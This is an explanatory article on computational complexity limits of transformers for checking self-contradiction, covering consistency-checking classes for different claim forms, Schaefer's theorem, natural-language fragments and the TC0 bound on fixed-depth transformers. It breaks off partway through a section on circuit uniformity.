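# Can a transformer detect contradictions in its own outputs? Complexity limits, chain of thought and measured self-contradiction

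## What does it mean for a model to contradict itself, and what is a complexity limit?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It contradicts itself when the claims in its text cannot all be true. Nearly all such models in use are transformers, a type of neural network. Researchers can test how often these models contradict themselves and how well they find contradictions when asked. They can also study self-contradiction mathematically, because a transformer's design fixes how many sequential steps of computation it performs before producing each token. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry they require, provides theorems about what can be computed in a fixed number of sequential steps.

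Suppose that a model summarises some witness statements and writes that Ann arrived before Ben, that Ben arrived before Carl, and that Carl arrived before Ann. Any two of these claims can be true together: the order Ann, Ben, Carl satisfies the first two, for instance, and the order Ben, Carl, Ann satisfies the last two. No order satisfies all three, since Ann would have had to arrive before herself. Two claims that cannot both be true, such as "Ann arrived before Ben" and "Ben arrived before Ann", form a *pairwise contradiction*. A *global contradiction* is a set of claims that cannot all be true together, even if every pair of them can. (Both notions presuppose that the claims concern the same occasion and use "before" in the same sense, which in ordinary prose a reader has to work out first.)

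So a method that compares claims two at a time can pass a text whose claims cannot all be true. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for every N from three upwards there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims that is inconsistent even though every pair in it is compatible. In a staff rota, for example, four people each worked one of three shifts, and there are six claims, one for each pair of people, that the two worked different shifts. Any five of these claims can be true together, but all six cannot, because there are only three shifts. He and colleagues call such a group a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, meaning that it is inconsistent but removing any one claim makes it consistent.

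Such a group can be as large as the text. Another of He and colleagues' constructions can be illustrated with a lamp. A list of claims records, for each hour of a day, whether someone flipped the switch or left it alone, and a final claim says that the lamp ended the day as it began. The list is consistent exactly when the number of flips is even. Changing a single hour from "left alone" to "flipped" reverses the answer, so checking consistency requires taking every claim into account. Checking every group of claims separately is also impractical, since 100 claims contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and more than 10^30 groups of all sizes.

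*Consistency checking* means deciding whether some assignment of truth values or objects makes every claim in a set true. Consistency is a weaker condition than truth. "Ann arrived before Ben" and "Ben arrived before Carl" are consistent, but both are false if the real order was Carl, Ben, Ann. An inconsistent set contains at least one false claim, but the inconsistency alone does not show which claim is false. Adding "Carl arrived before Ann" to the first two claims makes the set inconsistent, and an editor who deleted it to restore consistency would remove the only true claim.

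### Writing, judging at once, and judging after reasoning

A model can stay consistent without checking anything. A writer who settles on one order of arrival and reports only what holds in it will never produce the cycle of Ann, Ben and Carl. Avoiding contradictions can therefore be easier than finding them, but it can also be harder. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that some collections of texts are quick to check but impossible to generate quickly, assuming P ≠ NP (both classes appear in the table below). If a text lists constraints and then a solution to them, for instance, the reader only has to verify the solution, while the writer has to find it. A model that has already made many claims, without basing them all on one consistent situation, is in a similar position with each new sentence.

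Judging whether a finished text is consistent is a different task. The model reads the text and must answer yes or no in a single token. The fixed-depth limit concerns this task, in which the network runs once before answering.

The model may instead write out reasoning before it answers, usually called a *chain of thought*. Each token of this reasoning comes from another run of the network, which takes the earlier tokens as input. The amount of computation therefore grows with the length of the reasoning, so a theorem about a single run does not directly apply.

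### Inside a forward pass

A *forward pass* is one run of the network over its input, which yields the next token. The network first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. Position i computes a query vector qᵢ, every position j offers a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ, and the fit between query and key determines how much of the value at j reaches i. With d for the length of the keys, the weight is

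αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

and position i receives the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. A small network of fixed size then transforms the result at each position separately. In models that write text, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. For a yes/no verdict, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set it out, the network reduces that vector to one probability and accepts the text if the probability is at least one half.

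A layer can process all positions in parallel, because they all use the output of the previous layer. The layers themselves must run in order, so the number of sequential rounds equals the number of layers, however long the input is. In a network of 80 layers, each attention mechanism compares up to 10,000 pairs of positions for a text of 100 tokens, and up to ten billion for a text of 100,000 tokens. The longer text requires far more computation, but both texts take 80 rounds because the comparisons within each layer run in parallel. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens takes 80,000 sequential rounds, because it requires 1,000 passes through the network and each pass needs the token from the one before.

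A *fixed-depth transformer* has a number of layers that does not grow with the length of its input. Every transformer in ordinary use has fixed depth. In theory, a single transformer accepts inputs of any length, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that in practice models have a large but fixed maximum, for example 256,000 tokens.

### Circuits and the classes built from them

Theorists compare this kind of parallel computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that takes bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and thus the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

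A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Theorists study how the circuits' size and depth grow with input length. "Polynomial size" means the number of gates stays below some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. "Constant depth" means the depth does not grow at all. Theorists usually also require uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must generate all the circuits. Without this requirement, the choice of circuit for each length could encode the answers to a problem that no algorithm can solve.

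The table runs from the smallest class to the largest, and each class contains all those above it.

| Class | What it allows | An everyday problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and NOT gates | Is a given name on the guest list? |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Did more than half of the voters say yes? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, at most two inputs per gate, depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length | After a long series of shuffles, are five cups back where they started? |
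| L | Memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length | Can a passenger get from one station to another, if every line runs both ways? |
| NL | The same memory, with guesses allowed | The same question, if some lines run one way only |
| P | Time below a fixed power of the input length | Given recipes that turn ingredients into further ingredients, and supplies that never run out, can a cook make a certain cake? |
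| NP | Short proofs of yes-answers, which a machine can check in polynomial time | Does a social network contain a group of a given size in which everyone is a friend of everyone else? |

In NC1 each gate takes only two inputs, so a circuit needs about ten levels before 1,000 inputs can all affect the output, and about twenty for a million. The depth grows by one level each time the input doubles. A machine limited to L can store a few places in its input, such as the numbers of two or three stations, but not the list of stations it has already visited. A machine for NL can also guess which line to take next, and it answers yes if some series of guesses reaches the destination.

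The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its friendships, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups.

In one forward pass, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0, which is low in this table. This limit assumes *log precision*, meaning that the network's internal numbers use a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Majority gates matter here because attention averages over the whole input, and circuits with these gates can compute such averages at constant depth.

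### Reductions, completeness and conditional results

The main tool for showing that a problem is too hard for a class is the *reduction*, an easy-to-compute translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, one problem is to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. A map can be translated into a set of claims by writing, for each border, that the countries on either side have different colours, with red, green and blue the only options. The claims are consistent exactly when the map can be coloured. (The rota with four people and three shifts is a map in which four countries all border one another.) Any fast method for checking such claims would also be a fast method for colouring maps, so if map colouring is hard, checking the claims is hard too. The translation must be easy because otherwise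 it could solve the colouring problem itself, and the reduction would not show that checking the claims is hard.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Map colouring, the search for groups of friends and the search for values that satisfy a logical formula are all complete for NP, as are tens of thousands of other problems by Computational Complexity's count. A fast method for any one of them would therefore give fast methods for all. Strobl and colleagues explain that the puzzle of the five cups is complete for NC1, a lower class, under reductions that AC0 circuits can perform. If TC0 circuits could solve the puzzle, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

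It follows that if TC0 and NC1 are different, no family of TC0 circuits can follow the five cups, and no fixed-depth transformer with log precision can do so in one pass. This limit is a *conditional result*, because the implication is a theorem but its "if" is a conjecture that most theorists believe and nobody has proved. The step from AC0 to TC0 is the only one in the table known to add power, because AC0 circuits provably cannot take a majority vote. Kolaitis and Sengupta list even the question of whether TC0 equals P as open. Such separations are hard to prove because a lower bound has to rule out every possible circuit of the permitted kind, including those nobody has thought of.

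Recent mathematics by AI systems has not closed these gaps. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues OpenAI results up to 7 October 2026. They include a proof that coin flips add nothing to the power of L, but no title there announces a separation between any of the classes from TC0 to P. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

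Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) defended relying on unproved assumptions but conceded that some were strong enough to leave room for doubt. Two of those it named, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, have since been settled. OpenAI has proved the first, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. The second is false because it implies the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The weaker hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

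P ≠ NP is a more modest assumption and has not been refuted. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that TC0 is smaller than NP, but not that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which the result about the cups needs.

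### Long inputs and worst cases

Saying that a problem is outside TC0 means that every family of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits gets at least one input wrong. This claim is *asymptotic*, which means it describes behaviour as inputs grow without bound and does not specify the length at which errors begin. It has to be asymptotic because, as Strobl and colleagues observe, fixing a maximum length would make every problem finite and collapse many of the classes into one, since a large enough table of answers would solve any problem.

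The refuted hypothesis shows that a claim can be false asymptotically and still hold in practice. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm for the logical puzzles overtakes plain trial and error only above 10^10000 variables. Fortnow says in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat the method that practical solvers already use.

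A similar point applies to depth. The base-two logarithm of a million is about 20, and large models have more layers than that. A layer is not the same as a level of a circuit, but the comparison shows that a real network may still be able to solve a problem that needs logarithmic depth on texts of realistic length.

The assertion is also about the *worst case*. One input that the circuit gets wrong, at some length, is enough to make it true, even if the circuit handles every input anyone would want to try. According to Computational Complexity, P ≠ NP could therefore coexist with solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people actually have.

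Even if a problem is in TC0, a trained transformer won't necessarily solve it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that results of this kind set only upper bounds on what transformers can express. They don't show whether training will lead a network to a correct solution. For example, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which is the lamp problem in another form, is in TC0, and theorists have constructed a transformer that does it. But in experiments that Strobl and colleagues cite, transformers failed to learn the task on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

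## How hard is it to check a set of claims for consistency?

The difficulty depends mainly on the form of the claims. If a text contains only plain assertions and denials, checking it means looking for a claim that appears with its own denial. If every claim offers three alternatives, as in "Ann came, or Ben came, or Carl did not", nobody knows a method that stays fast on all inputs as the list grows. The table orders eight forms of claim from easy to hard. It assumes that someone has already translated the text into the form shown, so that each name and verb has one meaning throughout.

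| Form of the claims | Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertions and denials | "Ann came." "Ann did not come." | AC0 | Every contradiction is a pair, and a circuit can compare all pairs at once |
| Same/different claims about a yes/no question | "Ann and Ben voted the same way." "Ben and Carl voted differently." | L-complete | The check must find out who is linked to whom, through links that run both ways |
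| Before/after claims | "Ann arrived before Ben." | NL-complete | A contradiction is a cycle of one-way links |
| Two-option clauses (2-SAT) | "Ann came, or Ben did not." | NL-complete | Each clause gives two one-way links, and a contradiction is a cycle through a statement and its denial |
| Parity claims on three or more variables | "An odd number of Ann, Ben and Carl voted yes." | parity-L-complete | A contradiction may appear only when many claims are added together |
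| If-then rules with one conclusion (Horn clauses) | "If Ann and Ben came, Carl came." | P-complete | Each conclusion can trigger further rules, in a long sequence |
| General clauses (3-SAT) | "Ann came, or Ben came, or Carl did not." | NP-complete | Ruling out one option still leaves a choice |
| Full first-order sentences | "For every event there is an earlier one." | Undecidable | Such sentences can describe the run of any computer program |

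Parity-L, also written ⊕L, is defined like NL, except that its machines answer yes exactly when an odd number of series of guesses succeed. It contains L and lies inside P. Neither parity-L nor NL is known to contain the other, so the order of their rows is arbitrary.

### Claims that form paths

A set of plain assertions and denials is inconsistent only if it asserts and denies the same thing. A circuit can test every pair of claims in parallel and take the OR of the results, which needs only constant depth.

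Adding one form of claim, that two statements have the same truth value, is enough to take the problem out of this class. *The Complexity of Satisfiability Problems* (Allender, Bauland and colleagues, 2009) shows that the problem then becomes complete for L. The proof takes a network in which every line runs both ways and turns the question of whether a passenger can get from one station to another into a set of claims. Each station becomes a statement, and each line becomes the claim that the statements at its two ends have the same truth value. Two more claims make the starting station true and the destination false. If a route exists, the destination must also be true, which contradicts the last claim. If no route exists, making every reachable station true and all others false satisfies the whole set. The consistency check is itself in L because Omer Reingold proved in 2004 that logarithmic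 memory is enough to find out whether two points in such a network are connected.

"Different" claims can be checked in the same way, except that the truth value switches at each one. The set is inconsistent exactly when some closed loop of claims contains an odd number of "different" claims. This works because there are only two values, so if Ann voted yes and Ben voted differently, Ben voted no. On a rota with three shifts, if Ann worked in the morning and Ben worked a different shift, there are still two possibilities for Ben. Checking "different" claims about three shifts is the map-colouring problem again, and it is NP-complete.

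Each before/after claim links an event to a later one. If these links form a cycle, no order can satisfy all the claims. Otherwise, an order can be built by repeatedly choosing an event that no claim places after any remaining event. An NL machine can detect a cycle by guessing a starting event and then guessing which claim to follow at each step, remembering only the starting event and the current one. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved independently in 1987 that NL machines can also recognize when there is no cycle, and therefore when the claims are consistent.

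One can show that the problem is as hard as any in NL by translating the question of whether a passenger can make a journey on one-way lines into before/after claims. For a network of n stations, the translation uses n copies of each station, numbered by step, because the network may contain cycles that have nothing to do with the journey. Each claim places a copy of a station at one step before a copy at the next step, either of the same station or of one that a line reaches directly, so these claims alone contain no cycle. A final claim places the last copy of the destination before the first copy of the starting station. This creates a cycle, and so a contradiction, exactly when the passenger can make the journey.

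Two-option clauses look different but reduce to one-way links as well. "Ann came or Ben came" means that if Ann did not come, Ben did, and also that if Ben did not come, Ann did. Take the following five claims:

- Ann came or Ben came.
- If Ann came, Carl came.
- If Ben came, Carl came.
- If Carl came, Dora came.
- Carl and Dora did not both come.

If Carl did not come, then Ann did not come, so Ben did, so Carl did. If Carl came, then Dora came, so Carl did not. These links form a cycle through both "Carl came" and "Carl did not come", so neither can be true. A set of two-option clauses is inconsistent exactly when its links form a cycle through some claim and its negation.

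### A ring in which every claim matters

Same/different claims can also produce contradictions that involve the whole set, as in the lamp example of the previous section. In the general construction by He and colleagues, there are yes/no variables z₁ to z_{N+1} and fixed bits x₁ to x_N. For each i from 1 to N there is a claim

z_{i+1} = z_i ⊕ x_i,

where ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. So z_{i+1} equals z_i if x_i is 0, and is its opposite if x_i is 1. One more claim, z_{N+1} = z₁, closes the ring.

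Let N be 5, and let the bits be 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The six claims are then

z₂ = z₁ ⊕ 1, z₃ = z₂ ⊕ 0, z₄ = z₃ ⊕ 1, z₅ = z₄ ⊕ 1, z₆ = z₅ ⊕ 0, z₆ = z₁.

If z₁ is 0, the first five claims make z₂ through z₆ equal to 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last claim fails. If z₁ is 1, every value flips and the last claim fails again. Substituting each claim into the next gives z₆ = z₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ ⊕ x₅). The set is therefore consistent exactly when an even number of the bits are 1. Here three bits are 1, so the set is inconsistent.

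Without the claim z₄ = z₃ ⊕ 1, the values 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 for z₁ to z₆ satisfy the other five. Removing any other claim also leaves a consistent set, because it breaks the ring and no remaining claim links the two ends. All 62 smaller groups of claims are therefore consistent, and a checker that examined every group of up to five would find no contradiction.

He et al. point out that a checker cannot in general split a set of claims in two and judge the halves separately, because a contradiction may depend on claims from both. In the ring, this is true of every split. But the checker can succeed if it carries over a summary of each half as well as a verdict. The first three claims imply that z₄ equals z₁, and the last three imply that z₄ is the opposite of z₁, so one bit per half is enough to expose the contradiction.

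If the claims arrive in ring order, the consistency check is a parity test on the bits. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. TC0 circuits can compute it by using majority gates. With constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of the bits are 1, and a circuit can run this test for every k in parallel. The number of 1s is odd if, for some odd k, at least k bits are 1 but fewer than k + 1 are. For five bits, the circuit checks whether the number of 1s is exactly one, three or five.

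Shuffling the claims makes no difference if they are known to form a single ring, because XOR gives the same result in any order. If they may form several rings, the checker has to count the 1s in each ring separately, so it must work out which claims share a ring. The total isn't enough, because two rings with three 1s each are both inconsistent but together contain six 1s, an even number. Suppose only two of the bits are 1. The set is then consistent exactly when both lie on the same ring, so checking it means deciding whether two points of a network are connected.

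### When following links is not enough

A same/different claim passes a definite value from one variable to the other. A parity claim about three people does not: if Ann voted yes, the claim that an odd number of Ann, Ben and Carl voted yes shows only that Ben and Carl voted the same way. Consider three such claims:

- An odd number of Ann, Ben and Carl voted yes.
- An odd number of Carl, Dora and Eve voted yes.
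- An odd number of Ann, Ben, Dora and Eve voted yes.

Adding up the yes votes claim by claim gives a sum of three odd numbers, which is odd. But each person appears in exactly two claims, so every yes vote counts twice and the sum must be even. The claims are equations in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and a checker can solve them by the elimination method taught in school algebra. The checker uses one equation to remove a variable from the other equations and repeats this until it finds a solution or reaches 0 = 1, which takes polynomial time. Longer parity claims are no harder, since a checker can use auxiliary variables to split them into claims about three variables each.

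If-then rules with one conclusion, plain facts, and prohibitions such as "Carl and Dora did not both come" are all Horn clauses. An algorithm can check a set of them by starting with the facts, applying every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeating until nothing new follows. If the resulting statements violate no prohibition, the set is consistent, because every claim holds when exactly those statements are true. If they violate one, the set is inconsistent, because those statements must be true whenever the facts and rules hold. With n statements, this takes at most n rounds, since each round before the last adds at least one.

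Those rounds may have to happen in sequence, which is why the problem is P-complete. A circuit can be translated into rules. An AND gate becomes a rule with two conditions, and an OR gate becomes two rules with the same conclusion. To handle NOT gates, the translation uses separate statements for "this wire carries 1" and "this wire carries 0". Adding a rule that forbids the output from being 1 makes the set inconsistent exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Checking Horn clauses is therefore at least as hard as evaluating a circuit of unrestricted depth, which is a standard P-complete problem.

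General clauses can have three options, any of which may be a denial. If the checker rules out the first option, it still has to choose between the other two, and a choice that satisfies one clause may conflict with another. Checking every combination for n statements takes up to 2ⁿ trials. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, reduces the exponent to one that grows more slowly than n, but the running time is still not polynomial. A polynomial-time method would prove that P = NP.

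The number of options is only part of the reason. Consider a report that contains lists of possible visitors ("at least one of Ann, Ben and Carl was there") and plain statements that someone was or wasn't there. It is inconsistent only if it denies something it asserts or denies every name on some list. Allender and colleagues show that checking such a report is even easier than membership in AC0 implies, however many lists there are. Adding claims that two people were either both there or both absent makes the problem L-complete. Adding rules with one condition, such as "if Ann was there, so was Ben", makes it NL-complete. With these rules, their algorithm checks each list for a name from which no chain of rules leads to someone the report says was absent. It can check the lists separately because adding visitors never makes a list false, and a rule with one condition cannot depend on a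 combination of names. If rules could have two conditions, the algorithm could no longer treat the lists separately.

### Schaefer's theorem and its refinement

In 1978 Thomas Schaefer proved that, for any fixed, finite list of permitted forms of claim about yes/no variables, checking consistency is either in P or NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither, but none of them is a consistency problem of this kind.

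The problem is in P for six kinds of list. Two are trivial. In one, every permitted claim holds when all statements are true, and in the other, every permitted claim holds when all are false. The next three are lists of two-option clauses, parity claims and Horn clauses. The sixth is a list of clauses in which at most one option is a denial, the mirror image of Horn clauses.

*A Rendezvous of Logic, Complexity, and Algebra* (Chen, 2006) proves the theorem by studying how solutions combine. If two assignments of truth values satisfy a set of Horn clauses, so does the assignment that makes a statement true exactly when both of them do. For two-option clauses, giving each statement the value it has in at least two of three solutions produces another solution. For parity claims, the XOR of three solutions is also a solution.

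General clauses have no useful rule of this kind. "Ann, Ben or Carl came" is true if only one of them came, whichever one it was. Taking the majority value for each person across those three possible cases gives a case in which nobody came, which makes the claim false. Allender and colleagues note that the only operations that always produce a solution when applied to solutions of a 3-SAT problem are those that copy one of the originals.

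Schaefer's theorem groups very different problems together in P. Allender and colleagues separate them by allowing only translations that AC0 circuits can perform. They find exactly six types of problem, assuming that L, NL, parity-L, P and NP are all different. One type contains the problems in AC0, and each of the other five contains the complete problems for one of these classes. Chen's method of combining solutions is too coarse to separate the problems in AC0 from those complete for L. For example, permitting "same" claims alongside plain assertions and denials moves the problem from AC0 to L, but the same operations preserve the claims in both cases.

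Under this classification, for each form of yes/no claim, checking consistency is either in AC0 or at least as hard as every problem in L, and no form is complete for TC0 or NC1. The ordered ring is in TC0 but outside AC0 only because its input is arranged in a special way, whereas the theorem allows claims to be linked in any way.

The classification also covers only variables with two values. In 2017, Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved that the division into P and NP-complete problems holds for any finite number of values, so it also applies to rotas and maps. Neither theorem covers claims about before and after, because a time can take infinitely many values.

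### Sentences of English

Ordinary sentences also use "every", "some" and "no", as well as verbs that relate people to one another. The logician Ian Pratt-Hartmann has studied how such grammar affects the difficulty of checking consistency since the early 2000s. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) brings together several of his results for five fragments of English, each defined by a list of sentence patterns.

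| Grammar | Example from the fragment | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "Every", "some" and "no" with nouns and negation | "Some non-artist is not a beekeeper" | NL-complete |
| Relative clauses added | "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer" | NP-complete |
| Transitive verbs added | "Every carpenter admires some writer" | EXPTIME-complete |
| Transitive verbs inside relative clauses | "Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician" | EXPTIME-complete |
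| Pronouns that refer back | "Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him" | NEXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME allows running times of 2 raised to a fixed power of the input length, and NEXPTIME allows guesses in addition.

Without relative clauses, a sentence such as "every artist is a writer" is a one-way link from "artist" to "writer", and the check follows links as it does for two-option clauses. A relative clause adds an option. "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer" means that each person is a non-artist, a musician or a writer, which is a general three-option clause. One can therefore translate any 3-SAT problem into this fragment by turning each statement into a profession and adding a sentence that guarantees that at least one person exists. If the sentences are consistent, that person's professions give the truth values that solve the original problem.

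Claims with verbs can require other people to exist. If every carpenter admires some writer, any world with a carpenter must also contain a writer, who may in turn have to admire or avoid others. Twenty nouns allow about a million combinations of professions, and the checker may have to work out which of these can occur together. Unlike the NP result, the EXPTIME results rule out a polynomial-time method for these fragments whatever the answer to P versus NP, because EXPTIME has been proved larger than P.

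For the fragment with pronouns, Madusanka and colleagues show that the sentences can describe a grid of exponential size and the rules for covering it with tiles. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXPTIME-complete, so checking consistency in this fragment is at least that hard. It is no harder because all the sentences translate into first-order logic with only two variables, and a consistent set of such formulas is always true in some finite world of at most exponential size.

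Full first-order logic has no such guarantee. For example, these three claims can all be true together, but only in a world with infinitely many events: every event has an earlier one, no event is earlier than itself, and if one event is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, the first is earlier than the third. A search through finite worlds would never find one where all three hold. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide consistency in general for first-order logic. A set of first-order sentences can describe a program's run step by step and state that the program never stops. Such a set is consistent exactly when the program runs forever. A systematic search for proofs will eventually find a contradiction if a set is inconsistent, but may never end if it is consistent.

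A typical set of sentences can be much easier to check than these worst-case classes suggest. Madusanka and colleagues note that random 3-SAT problems with few clauses per variable are almost always consistent, while those with many are almost always inconsistent. The answer is hard to predict only in a narrow range around 4.17 clauses per variable. They generated random sets of sentences to find a similar region for each of the five fragments, and drew their test problems for language models from those regions. On random sets from outside them, a model could score well by counting sentences.

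### Checking claims against a known world

Checking claims against a fully described world is much easier than checking whether they are consistent with each other. Logicians call the easier task *model checking*, where "model" means the described world. For example, given a 3-SAT problem and a truth value for every statement, a constant-depth circuit can look up the three options in each clause, take their OR, and then take the AND over all clauses. Finding truth values that satisfy every clause, however, is NP-complete. Chen uses the same distinction to explain why all the problems in Schaefer's theorem are in NP.

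The ring becomes easy for the same reason. Given values for z₁ to z₆, the checker tests each of the six claims by comparing two values, and accepts if all six hold. It doesn't have to compute the parity of the whole ring. Because the values are fixed, it can check each claim separately, whereas a search for values has to satisfy all the claims together.

A circuit can also check sentences with "every" and "some" against a finite list of people, with their professions and a record of who admires whom. To test "every carpenter admires some writer", it takes an OR over the writers for each carpenter and then an AND over the carpenters. For a fixed first-order sentence, the circuit's depth does not grow with the number of people, but its size does. Three nested uses of "every" or "some" in a world of 100 people can require checking a million combinations. Madusanka and colleagues likewise describe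 model checking with natural language as computationally simpler than deciding satisfiability.

If a set of claims all match a complete record of events, they are consistent, because the record describes a situation in which they are all true. A mismatch shows only that some claim is false on that record, and false claims can still be consistent with one another. An editor who has the complete arrivals log can compare a summary with it line by line and find every false statement about the order. With only the witnesses' statements, the editor has to find out whether any order fits them all.

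## What can a transformer compute in one forward pass?

The TC0 limit from the first section applies to transformers with log precision. Some simplified versions are limited to the smaller class AC0 because their attention cannot count. Theorists proved the AC0 limit first.

### Attention to a single position

Real transformers use *softmax attention*, the weighted average described in the first section, in which every position receives some weight. *Unique hard attention* is a simpler version in which each position takes its value only from the position with the highest score, or from the leftmost if several tie.

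*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that the first layer attends to them, then does the same for each later layer. Most bits remain free, but the output now depends on at most a fixed number of them, however long the input is. A long enough input therefore has a free bit that does not affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer gets one of the two inputs wrong.

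*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) showed that if each attention head selects a single position, everything the transformer can compute is in AC0, even if its numbers have unlimited precision and its components compute arbitrary functions. This is because the number of different values a position can hold is at most polynomial in the number of tokens, n. A position's initial value depends only on its token and its place in the input, so the number of possible values starts out proportional to n. In each layer, the new value depends on the old one and on the values that the attention heads select. With H heads, N possible values become at most N^(H+1), which is polynomial in n after a fixed number of layers. A circuit can therefore label every value with a number of bits proportional to log n and replace every function with a lookup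 table. To find the highest score, it compares all pairs of scores at once.

A network of this kind can still recognize palindromes with two layers of one head each. The first layer compares each letter with the one at the same distance from the other end, and the second searches for a mismatch. But Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that such a network cannot solve every problem in AC0.

The limit disappears with *averaging hard attention*, a small change in which a position averages the values of all positions that tie for the highest score. If all scores are equal, it averages over the whole input. For a string of bits, this average is the proportion of 1s, and comparing it with one half gives a majority vote, which AC0 circuits cannot compute. Softmax attention can average over the whole input in the same way.

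### The proof for log precision

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the TC0 bound for softmax attention in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume that the vector at each position and every intermediate result each take at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. With that many bits, a position can store the locations of a few others but not the whole text.

The first step of the proof is to show that a shallow circuit can compute any function of c log n bits. There are only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so the circuit can contain a table of all the answers. It has a NOT gate for each input bit, an AND gate for each possible input, and an OR gate for each output bit, connected to the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit should be 1. Its depth is 3, however complicated the function, and with m output bits its size is at most n^c + c log n + m. This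 step depends on the precision, because a function of n bits would need a table with 2^n rows.

A table cannot handle attention as a whole, because attention adds up values from all n positions. AC0 circuits cannot compute such a sum exactly, since the last binary digit of a sum of n bits is their parity. Majority gates make it possible. Suppose 1,000 binary numbers are written one below the other. A circuit can count the 1s in every column in parallel, just as the parity circuit in the previous section counted the 1s in its input. Each count is at most 1,000, so it fits in ten bits. The lowest bits of all the counts form one number, the next-lowest bits form another, and so on. This replaces the 1,000 numbers with ten that have the same sum, and a few more steps of constant depth can add those ten.

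The network uses floating-point numbers, which have the form m·2^e. Merrill and Sabharwal multiply them all by the same power of two to turn them into integers. Because e has only about log n bits, these integers have at most polynomially many digits. The circuit adds them exactly, then truncates the sum to the original precision.

The circuit for one layer does the following for all positions in parallel. Here, d⊕ is the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers.

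1. Compute the attention score for every pair of positions (depth 3).
2. Add up the scores for each position (depth d⊕).
3. Divide each score by that total and multiply it by the other position's value (depth 3).
4. Add up the results (depth d⊕).
5. Apply the small network that transforms each position separately (depth 3).

A layer therefore takes depth 9 + 2d⊕. Turning the tokens into vectors at the start takes another 3, so a transformer with d layers corresponds to a circuit of depth

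3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

For 80 layers, the circuit depth is 723 + 160d⊕, regardless of text length. The number of gates grows only polynomially with text length.

The proof does not depend on the network's weights or on the formula for its attention scores, since a table can hold any function of a few bits. So further training or a different scoring function cannot take a network past the bound, as long as the number of layers is fixed and the numbers stay short. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. A transformer trains efficiently because it processes all positions at once, and they speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

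### One procedure and one sentence for all lengths

The argument so far gives a circuit for each input length, but it does not show that the circuits are uniform in the sense of the first section. Without uniformity, even AC0 contains problems that no algorithm can solve. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, the circuit for length n can always output 1 if program n eventually halts and always output 0 if it does not. Each circuit is trivial, but no algorithm can work out the right circuit for every length. A bound that allowed such families could not place transformers below classes like L and P, which contain only problems that algorithms can solve.

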